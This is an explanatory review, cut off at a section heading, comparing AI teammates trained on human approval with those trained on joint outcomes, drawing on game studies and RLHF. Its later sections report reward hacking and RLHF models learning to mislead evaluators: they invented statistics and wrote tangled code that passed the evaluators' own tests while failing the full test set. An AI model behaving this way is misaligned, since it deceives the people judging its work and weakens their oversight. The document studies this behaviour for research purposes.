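# Whether AI Teammates Should Be Optimized for Human Approval or for Joint Outcomes

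## What it means to train a teammate for approval or for results

An AI teammate is a system that takes its own actions alongside a person towards a shared goal. Examples include a program that plays a cooperative game with a human partner and a coding agent that edits the same files as a programmer. Developers train many such systems to increase a number, which can measure either approval or the joint outcome. Approval is what a person says or shows they like about the agent, through ratings, choices between agents, or acceptance of its work. The joint outcome is the result that the person and agent achieve together, as distinct from the agent's own score.

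Approval and results often go together, since people tend to like partners who help them do well. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 59 people play a cooking game with two agents in five kitchens. In four of the kitchens, people delivered significantly more dishes with one agent than with the other, and they mostly preferred the agent they scored higher with.

They can also come apart. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which targets drift across a circular field and a person and an agent race around intercepting them, each catch adding points to a team score. One agent, named Ignorant, planned the most valuable route it could find and had no information about which target the person was chasing. Another, named Omit, used the same planner but left out any target the person had clicked on or would hit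 along the way. With at most five targets on the screen, the teams with Ignorant scored highest and the teams with Omit came close behind. Yet 82% of the players who had tried both preferred Omit. Ignorant did not confuse them. They rated their grasp of its intentions about as high as for any other agent, and described it as a poor teammate all the same. (Each player met only two of the study's five agents, so if the draw was even the 82% rests on about 29 people.)

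Ignorant did slightly better on points, but players preferred Omit by a large margin, so which one a developer should build depends on which measure matters more.

### Reward and the joint outcome

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Nobody tells it which actions are right. Since the payoff may arrive many steps after the action that earned it, training pushes up a sum over time. McDonald and Gonzalez write the aim of agent $i$ in a team as

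$$\max_{\pi^i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t>0} (\gamma^i)^t\, R^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

where $\pi^i$ is the agent's policy (its rule for picking an action from what it observes), $R^i$ is the reward, $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $\gamma^i$ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. The bold $\mathbf{a}_t$ stands for the actions of everyone on the team, so the agent's reward depends partly on a partner it does not control. The formula leaves open what $R$ is. A developer can put in delivered meals or a thumbs-up, and the training procedure will push up either one.

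A developer who wants joint outcomes has to reward the pair rather than the agent alone. Suppose a player is about to reach a target worth ten points and the agent takes it first. The agent gains ten points that the player would have earned, so the team gains nothing and the player has wasted the trip. Ignorant did this more than any other agent in the interception game. It had the highest individual score of the five agents, while the people who played with it had the lowest individual scores. When the field held up to 15 targets, teams with Omit scored slightly higher than teams with Ignorant, though the gap was too small to count as a real difference.

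Researchers mostly study joint outcomes in games, where a team score is exact and takes no effort to collect. The most common is the video game Overcooked. In the simplified version that laboratories use, two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and carry it to a serving area. Both cooks receive a reward of 1 for every dish, whoever delivered it. Kitchen layouts vary, so in a cramped one the cooks get in each other's way, while in another the left-hand cook can only pass supplies to a partner who does everything else.

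The card game Hanabi tests something closer to mind-reading. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5 in each colour. Players work together to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or number in their partner's hand. Discarding a card or successfully playing a 5 earns a token back. The game ends after three misplayed cards. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, up to 25. Because hints are scarce, good players also read meaning into which hint their partner chose to give.

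Most agents for these games learn through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, because training takes more steps than a human partner could practically play. McDonald and Gonzalez trained their Overcooked agents for 500 million steps, which would take a human partner making three moves a second more than five years of nonstop play. The drawback of self-play is that the copies can settle on conventions that no newcomer understands.

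Players were baffled by a learned teammate in Hanabi, as they had not been in the interception game. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play with a learned agent and with one that follows hand-written rules. Average scores with the two agents did not differ. Three players reached 24 points with the learned agent and had far higher totals with it (70 against 35 in one case), but all three still gave the rule-based agent the strongest preference the form allowed. One participant said of the learned agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

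### Ways of measuring approval

People sometimes give approval while the work is going on. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on certain cells. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The experimenters scripted the dog to behave badly, adequately or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and to take the same adequate route in the last round for every group. Trainers whose dog had been bad gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, while those whose dog had been adequate gave it −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8.

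So the number on the slider did not measure the step. It measured the step against what the trainer had come to expect, which MacGlashan and colleagues model with a quantity that reinforcement learning already had, the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q$ is the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on as usual, and $V$ is the long-run reward from carrying on as usual from the start. Praise in this sense fades as the behaviour becomes normal. If training adds it up like an ordinary reward, the agent can end up repeating a loop of actions to collect more praise.

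Approval can also come after the work is over, usually through a questionnaire. Mayer and colleagues had players rate eight statements, such as "The bot and I were a team", from 1 to 7. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops rating scales for this purpose from three studies with 409 participants. In its Hanabi study, players learned whether their partner had been a person or a machine after the games but before the questions, so knowing this couldn't affect their play but could have affected their ratings.

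What a person knows when they judge matters more than the form they fill in. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton distinguish "prejudgement", where an expert decides whether a proposed action is good, from a report by someone who has lived with the result. For example, an expert can grade a cake recipe, or someone who ate the cake can report whether it was tasty. Here, "hindsight rating" means approval given once the consequences are known.

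People can also choose between agents, as the players did with Ignorant and Omit. A standard statistical model, which Mayer and colleagues use, turns such choices into scores by assuming that each agent has a utility $U$ and that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = U_X - U_Y$$

Equal utilities give an even split, and an 82% preference corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.5. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on human judgements, often relies on the same rule. Developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the agent to score well with that model. Comparisons give only relative information, so Omit and Ignorant could both be bad even though Omit beat Ignorant.

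Finally, approval can be implicit. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on whether programmers accept suggestions by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions throughout the day based on programmers' responses. This provides more feedback than any survey could, but programmers judge a suggestion by how it looks, usually before running the code.

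### Two proxies

A team score and a rating are both proxies, measurable stand-ins that can differ from what the person wants. A programmer wants software that works next year, and a cook may want dinner out on time without a partner getting in the way. McDonald and Gonzalez point out that people often care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself, which a count of dishes doesn't measure. A rating can reflect how the work was done, but not anything the rater failed to notice.

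Training widens the gap between approval and results. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the law to a 1984 work by the economist Charles Goodhart. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

A toy case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the simplest reason why this happens. Let $X$ be the true value of an agent's behaviour and let the proxy be $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise: the rater's mood, say, or the luck of the deal in Hanabi. If both are normally distributed, the true value to expect behind a proxy score of $\hat{x}$ is

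$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When noise and true value vary equally, the fraction is one half, so an agent rated two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. The other point is expected to be noise, which choosing the top scorer selects for. In this toy case, a higher proxy score still predicts a better agent, but by a smaller margin than the scores suggest. In the same paper's experiments, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy kept climbing, so either the noise was less well-behaved than in the toy case or something besides noise was involved.

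### Approval as the goal and approval as evidence

Much of the disagreement over approval is about how training uses it. In RLHF, the agent's reward is the predicted approval itself, so an answer that fools the rater earns as much reward as one that deserves the rating. The alternative is to treat approval as evidence of the person's goal, which the agent does not know and has to infer from praise, corrections and choices.

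In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train an assistant of this sort to help build houses in Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks. They model the task as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share one reward, $R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state, both their actions, and a parameter $\theta$ that only the person can see, here the plan of the finished house. In one episode the assistant builds the walls too high and the person breaks a single block. An agent trained on approval would treat this as disapproval. The assistant instead infers the intended height and removes the other extra blocks. Because its reward comes from the finished house, it gains nothing by misleading the person.

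An earlier framework spells out how to read such clues. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats any piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options, and assumes that people pick better options more often:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)$$

The function $\psi$ translates the choice into the behaviour it stands for, $r$ is the hidden reward, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random and carry no information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this framework to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen for it to stop rather than continue, which is evidence about what they want.

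This approach learns from people's approval but optimizes for outcomes, so it is only as good as its model of why people approve. A system that assumed praise always marks good behaviour would have misread the dog trainers, who praised a mediocre step because the previous ones had been worse. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate human model is essential.

### The two positions

The case for training on approval starts with the fact that the work belongs to the person, who knows what it is for. Much of what people value in a partner, such as being left a real share of the job, doesn't appear in any score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found in a study of 241 Hanabi players that the team's score only weakly predicted how people rated their partner. Approval also matters for joint outcomes, because a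 teammate can't produce any if people refuse to work with it.

The case for training on joint outcomes is that people can only approve of what they already understand. Silver and Sutton argue that this puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on any agent that learns from human judgments. An agent rewarded for the pair's result, such as a delivered dish, can't earn that reward through flattery, and it loses reward whenever it confuses, crowds or misleads its partner. If the person's experience matters, their report of what happened to them can count as one of the results.

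## What people approve of in a teammate

People care about the experience of working with a teammate as well as the result, so their approval matters for its own sake. Approval also affects results if people stop using tools they dislike.

### Algorithm aversion

Much of the evidence that people give up on useful tools comes from forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose whether to tie their pay to the future predictions of a statistical algorithm or of a human forecaster. People who had first seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had just watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

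A made-up example shows what this can do to joint outcomes. Let $p$ be the share of people who use an agent, $J_1$ the average result with it and $J_0$ the average result without it. The average over everyone is

$$J = p\,J_1 + (1-p)\,J_0$$

Suppose people score 8 alone and 10 with a pleasant agent. If 90% of them use it, the average score is 9.8. A more skilful but irritating agent raises its users' scores to 12, but the average exceeds 9.8 only if more than 45% of people use it. A laboratory test that has everyone use the agent sets the share of users, $p$, to 1, so the more skilful agent will always score higher.

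People also leave tools unused for reasons that have little to do with liking them. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who sees an algorithm's forecast and has some information of their own. Because a worker who never overrides the algorithm may have trouble justifying their job, the worker overrides it even when their own information is less accurate, which makes the final forecasts less accurate. Making the algorithm friendlier would not change this behavior in the model. The result is theoretical, but it is consistent with studies in which people who saw an algorithm's forecast still did worse than the algorithm.

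*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) surveys earlier work and reports that people avoid algorithms in some settings and welcome them in others. In that work, believing that an algorithm was effective increased people's reliance on it more than unease reduced it. So an algorithm's skill still matters a lot, provided people can see it.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts, with pay that depended on accuracy. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the researchers allowed only very small adjustments. They also performed better as a result. Here, giving people the control they liked improved the joint outcome because it got them to use the better forecaster.

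People have much more to like or dislike in a teammate than in a forecasting algorithm, because a teammate acts in the same space as they do, while the algorithm only provides a number. Four studies of games have measured both how much people liked their teammate and the score.

### Two Hanabi agents with equal scores

In 2021, Siu and colleagues tested two Hanabi agents with human players, expecting them to score higher with the learned agent, Other-Play, and to prefer it. Other-Play was trained with a variant of self-play that discourages private conventions, and no published agent had scored better with unfamiliar AI partners. The other agent, SmartBot, had the highest score of any rule-based agent when paired with a copy of itself. Each of the 29 players played three games with each agent. The researchers varied the order and did not tell players which agent was which. Players rated a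 dozen statements after every game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

Average scores did not differ, but in the final comparison players favoured SmartBot over Other-Play on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill. They were split only on an eighth question, about mental workload, because some had stopped trying to work with Other-Play and so found it undemanding. "At this point, I don't know what the point is," one player said after it had failed to act on several hints.

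The dislike came mainly from experienced players. The ten novices rated the two agents about the same. The 19 self-described experts rated SmartBot much as the novices did, but they rated Other-Play more than one standard deviation lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, which stops working when a partner has unfamiliar habits. For example, some Other-Play agents use a hint about colour to tell their partner to discard the fifth card in their hand, which a person could only learn by watching many games. The scores loosely fit this explanation, since more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot, while the link between experience and score was weaker and not significant with Other-Play. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also notes that algorithm aversion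 is often stronger among experts in a field, who are likely to get specialised AI first.

People strongly preferred one of two partners that scored about equally, so this result doesn't show that they prefer a worse-scoring partner. With 29 players and a lot of luck in the deal, the study could have missed a real difference in score in either direction. The three players who reached 24 points with Other-Play chose SmartBot despite scoring far lower with it, and so did the player with the highest combined total, who made 68 points with Other-Play and 54 with SmartBot. But four cases are too few to say how many points people in general would give up for a partner they like.

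### What went with a good rating

By 2025, Siu and colleagues had a much larger sample of 241 players and a wider range of eight agents, from SmartBot and Other-Play to RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. Each player played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each agent was practice. Players then rated the agent on statements such as "The bot and I have good teamwork" and "The bot is predictable". The researchers added six of these ratings to get a teamwork rating with a maximum of 35.

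The score that a player and agent reached together correlated with this rating at $r = 0.35$, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Much of that comes from RandomBot, since it plays terribly and people can tell. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.20 and the share to about 4%. An agent's average score with separately trained versions of itself predicted its rating slightly better ($r = 0.23$) than its score with people did. Still, every correlation in the study was weak to moderate, and Siu and colleagues doubt that a single general-purpose reward for good teamwork exists.

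Agents that made obvious mistakes more often got lower ratings. One such mistake is discarding a card that the agent knows it could play right now. With RandomBot excluded, the fitted rating drops 9 points for every extra 1% of turns on which an agent does this. None of the seven remaining agents did it on more than 0.5% of turns, so the difference within the range of the data is at most 4 or 5 points out of 35. The comparison also covers only a few agents, which differed in many other ways.

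Players could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, which had no effect on the agent. When players pressed it after the agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent had enough information to identify the card as unplayable. When they pressed it after a discard, 13% of the time the agent had enough information to identify the card as playable. These blunders explain a good part of the annoyance, but most of the complaints were about something else.

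A good move can look like a mistake, which is a problem for developers of AI teammates. Siu and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Observers thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake until it turned out to be decisive. An opponent's trust doesn't matter in Go, but in a team game, a move like that could lose the partner's confidence before its benefit becomes clear. Siu and colleagues propose either training the agent to avoid such moves, by adding measures of behaviour to its reward, or explaining them to the person beforehand. Training the agent to avoid them could keep the partner's approval but lower the team's score.

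People in the 2025 study also did not dislike learned agents in general. They gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning. The most basic version of these agents plays only on what the cards and hints literally reveal, and each further version assumes that its partner plays like the version before. The most advanced version that people played with also had the best average score with a copy of itself, 24.2 out of 25, and almost never discarded a card that it knew it could play. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings. These ratings resemble those of the 2021 novices more than those of the experts, perhaps because the new players came from a general subject pool and university mailing lists rather than from a group dominated by keen Hanabi players.

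People often say that they want a predictable teammate, and it would be natural to conclude that they want one that does the same few things over and over. The Hanabi data go against this. Siu and colleagues measured how varied an agent's moves were with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{x} p(x)\log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often the agent makes move $x$, out of 20 possible moves. The exponential of $H$ can be read as the number of moves that, used equally often, would give the same $H$. HolmesBot, a rule-based agent, had the narrowest range, equivalent to about 13 moves. Apart from RandomBot, one of the off-belief agents had the widest, at about 17. Across the seven agents other than RandomBot, those with more varied moves tended to get higher ratings ($r = 0.30$).

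This correlation does not show that people like surprises, because the measure of variety pools moves from every situation in the game. An agent could use many different moves over a game and still be easy to predict at each turn, if it always reacts to the same situation in the same way. Predictability was also one of the six things that the teamwork rating counted. Variety is hard to separate from competence here, since HolmesBot averaged only 6 points when paired with other kinds of agent. The correlation also disappears when RandomBot is included. Siu and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse in some jobs, such as manufacturing, where people may want a partner that repeats the same action exactly.

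### Leaving the player something to do

In the interception game, Mayer and colleagues built three more agents on top of Omit, which stays away from the player's targets. Each player met two of the five agents and chose between them twice, once with up to five targets on the field and once with up to 15. The table gives the share of choices each agent won against all the others.

| Agent | What it does | Chosen, up to 5 targets | Chosen, up to 15 targets |
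|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the most valuable route and has no information about the player's target | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Plans the same way but leaves out targets the player is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Omit, but only catches targets in the half of the field away from the player | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Omit, but pauses before going after each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

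Ignorant did much worse on approval in every case. Omit's teams scored about as well as Ignorant's, so a developer could have chosen Omit and gained most of the approval in this game while giving up almost no points.

The gap between the player's score and the agent's score predicted which agent people chose, while either score alone predicted little. Players preferred agents that scored about as much as they did, and they disliked being outscored by the agent more than outscoring it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets the players were already chasing. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want a partner that lets them contribute meaningfully.

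Objective measures like these predicted 62% of individual choices, compared with about half for guessing. Players' ratings of the agents, for qualities such as teamwork and similarity to their own playing style, predicted 84% of choices with few targets and 81% with many. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since players rated the agents just before choosing, and someone who has already called one agent a better teammate will probably pick it.

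Players liked an agent that left them the valuable targets, but not when it was obviously wasting its time. Bottom-Feeder was the favourite when there were few targets, because it caught the small ones and left the valuable ones to the player. With 15 targets on the field, there were always better things for it to catch. Its popularity fell from 67% to 44%, and players rated it less competent than any other agent.

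### Control over the partner

McDonald and Gonzalez asked whether people would like a partner better if they could tell it what to do. To find out, they needed an agent whose habits a player could change on the spot, and their training method, Behavior Shaping, produces one. It starts from the ordinary reward for the team and adds rewards for particular behaviours:

$$r'_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \psi_k(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t \mid \omega_k)$$

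$R$ is the team's usual reward for delivered dishes. Each $\psi_k$ is a reward for one behaviour, and the weight $\omega_k$ sets how large it is and whether it is positive or negative. The three behaviours in the cooking game were putting an onion in the pot, dishing up the soup and delivering it. If the onion weight is −1, the agent loses a point for every onion it adds. An agent that filled a pot by itself would lose 3 points and earn 1 when the soup was delivered, so it does better to leave the onions to its partner.

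At the start of every training game, the procedure draws new weights at random and shows them to the agent, so a single network learns many styles of play and how to switch between them when the weights change. Both cooks learn this way, so each practises with many kinds of partner, which prepares the agent for people it has never met. After training, a person can set the weights by hand. McDonald and Gonzalez gave players three settings for each behaviour: "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) and "Encourage" (+1).

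This agent did better than one trained through ordinary self-play in their 59-person experiment, where its controls stayed hidden. It had an advantage in every kitchen except one, where a single cook has to do all three adjustable jobs, so changing the weights gave the other cook little useful practice.

The second experiment had 116 participants. Each person played in two kitchens, with three kinds of partner in each: one whose settings they chose, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one whose settings were hidden. All three were the same agent. After three rounds with each, players chose a partner for a final round. McDonald and Gonzalez fitted a statistical model to these choices, and in every kitchen it predicted that most people would pick the partner they could control.

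Players could set two switches on the controllable partner before the round. For a given score, they rated it 1.39 points more enjoyable than the hidden one, on a scale with 21 steps. Each additional dish delivered raised enjoyment by 1.23 points, so having this control raised it slightly more than delivering one more dish.

Predictability could explain part of this preference, but not all of it. A player who knows the settings knows roughly what the agent will do. Yet players found the partner with visible but fixed settings just as predictable as the one they controlled, and still rated the controllable one more enjoyable and more effective. They also reacted more strongly to whether a partner had followed its settings when they had chosen those settings themselves.

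The settings people chose also suggest, according to McDonald and Gonzalez, that they put predictability ahead of the number of dishes they made. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, which gives the agent a single clear role, even though other settings scored as well or better. Players earned a bonus for each dish, so this choice could cost them money.

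A simpler possibility is that players didn't know which settings were best. They had only three rounds with the controls in each kitchen and nine combinations to try, and splitting the jobs is a sensible first guess for two cooks working together. Of the remaining two kitchens, one gave mixed results. In the other, the agent has to do all the adjustable jobs, and the vast majority of players encouraged it to do everything. The evidence that people prefer to have control is much firmer than the evidence that they will give up results for predictability. Predictability is also useful regardless of taste, because it helps a person notice when an agent is going wrong.

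### Results that point the other way

Several agents have done well on score and approval together without any training on approval. One comes from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Its agent tries to work out what sort of cook it has been paired with. A model first learns to predict players' next moves from recorded games between AI agents, and the researchers sort the playing styles it finds into $K$ groups. They then train the agent to play well with partners from each group. During a game with a new partner, every group makes a prediction of the partner's next move, and the groups that predict well gain weight:

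$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $\tilde{w}_c$ is the weight of group $c$ after the latest prediction, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The agent acts as though its partner belongs to the group with the highest weight. Spreading a small share $\alpha$ evenly over all groups keeps every weight above zero, so the agent can adapt if its partner switches strategy partway through.

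In a study with 119 people, teams with this agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents. Players also rated it higher on trust and on how fluently the team worked than one of the two, which was trained to play well with a fixed population of partners. The agent learned from game scores with a wide variety of partners and saw no human data in training, including ratings. This is good evidence for training on joint outcomes, at least when the training partners are varied enough to prepare the agent for real people.

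The opposite case is a teammate that helps people but makes the work less pleasant. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) put 905 people into three-person teams for ten-minute text chats. Some teams were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. The researchers instructed each agent to be either supportive, encouraging people and pushing for consensus, or contrarian, challenging people and dissenting. They didn't tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and participants correctly identified only 31% of the AI teammates. Everyone did the task alone before and after the chat, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved.

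In the analytical task, participants imagined they had crash-landed in a freezing wilderness and ranked salvaged items by their usefulness for survival. The researchers compared these rankings with those of experts. People who had talked with one other person and one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams. No such benefit appeared in the creative writing or ethics tasks.

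In teams of two people and one contrarian AI, psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being put down for it, was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower than in all-human teams. Outside raters scored the quality of the discussion 0.86 standard deviations lower. Satisfaction with the team was also lower, but by less, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A developer who trained on psychological safety would probably have removed the contrarian agent, but one who trained on overall satisfaction might not have noticed much wrong with it.

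Teams of two people and one supportive AI had better discussions than all-human teams, with no loss of psychological safety. On the survival task, people paired with two supportive AIs also improved by 0.62 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams. So agents could help people with the task without disagreeing with them. Yan and colleagues recommend adjusting how much an agent challenges people to suit the task.

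People don't always want to be in charge. In experiments that Matthew Gombolay and colleagues published in 2015, people assembled kits alongside a robot and a human assistant. Depending on the condition, the person assigned the jobs, shared that decision with the robot, or left it to the robot. The robot divided up the work better than people did, and people preferred to give it the authority. They still valued human teammates more than robot ones.

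The control people liked in the cooking game was quite different from the control they gave up in the assembly experiments, though the findings seem to conflict. Overcooked players set two switches before the round and then cooked. People in the assembly experiments had to plan everyone's work while doing their own share. People may like to steer a partner when it takes little effort, and be glad to give up control when it means managing the work. The forecasting studies fit this too, since people there were content with permission to make small changes.

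### What short games leave out

All four game studies were brief. A round in McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment lasted 45 seconds, Mayer and colleagues' whole session took 25 minutes, and players in the 2021 Hanabi study had three games with each agent. The Hanabi players' scores rose significantly from the first set of games to the second, so they were still learning when the study ended. After 50 games, an expert might have worked out Other-Play's odd hints and come to appreciate them, or might equally have given up on the agent for good. Nobody in these studies had the chance to do either, so the results can't show whether people would abandon a teammate they dislike. That possibility is the main practical reason for a developer to worry about approval.

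Players also had little money at stake. Mayer and colleagues paid every player the same $5, so choosing a slightly lower-scoring partner cost nothing. The 2025 Hanabi study paid a dollar for each point of the average score, and the cooking game paid for each dish, but these are still small sums. A patient whose doctor works with an AI probably cares far more about the diagnosis than about how pleasant the doctor finds the software, so a preference for Omit over Ignorant is weak evidence of how people would choose in that setting.

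People play games partly to have something to do, which may be why they disliked an agent that did most of the scoring. Someone with a stack of invoices to process might be delighted by an agent that processes them all. The preference for an even split could be strong in work that people enjoy or take pride in, and absent elsewhere.

It was also fairly easy to judge a partner accurately in these games, because the score was on the screen, the agent's moves were visible, and a bad decision usually had consequences within about a minute. Nobody had trained the agents on the ratings, so they hadn't learned to look better than they were. A programmer who accepts a coding agent's change may not find out for months whether it was good, and by then the agent may have been trained extensively on what programmers accept.

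## How training on approval works and where it fails

Developers train chatbots and coding agents on people's approval, usually through RLHF. Such an agent can earn more approval by doing better work, or just by getting better at impressing the person judging it.

### From judgements to a reward

RLHF starts with a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good responses. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people have time to give, so developers use the ones they have to fit a reward model. This is a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a score $r(x,y)$. For each comparison, the fitting procedure tries to lower

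$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, it gave that choice a probability of 88%, and the penalty is only 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the penalty is 2.13, and the procedure changes the scores much more.

Next, developers train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score for each answer as the reward, so no person needs to read the answers.

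Training on approval works under ideal conditions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) reviews an earlier proof that covers raters who see everything that happens and choose according to the statistical rule above. With unlimited comparisons, their choices reveal how much they value every outcome, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. An agent trained perfectly on those values would do what the raters wanted. So when RLHF goes wrong, at least one of these conditions has failed.

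Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that help show where training on approval fails. True correctness, $R^*$, is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Human judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic stand-in that the agent learns from, usually a reward model.

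If the training reward differs from human judgement, the agent can find answers that score well but that anyone would reject. Wen and colleagues mention a 2017 summarising model, trained on an automatic score called ROUGE, that ended up writing barely readable summaries. A developer who reads a few of those summaries will notice the problem. If human judgement differs from correctness, reading a few answers may not help, because the same mistakes can fool the developer too.

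### Wrong answers that people accepted

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF could produce this second, convincing kind of mistake. They used two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

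The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, one with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other with a general reward model that had learned from 38,716 comparisons of chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, and the researchers therefore rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. People's verdicts correlated more closely with this rule ($r = 0.59$) than with true correctness ($r = 0.49$), and almost as closely as with one another's verdicts ($r = 0.63$).

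Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged the model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. Readers could see the passage, and programmers could run their own tests. The table shows the results, and its last column gives the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

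| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers, which would be wrong half the time.

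The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and their time on programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every run, so a few gullible people don't explain the change.

The trained reading model invented evidence more convincingly. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which revealed the errors. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the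 full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and had an error that people could easily find.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained both models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than in the main runs. Evaluators of the reading model often chose "unsure" because training had not rewarded the model for arguing well. This suggests that the persuasiveness came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

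### The rerun with the full story

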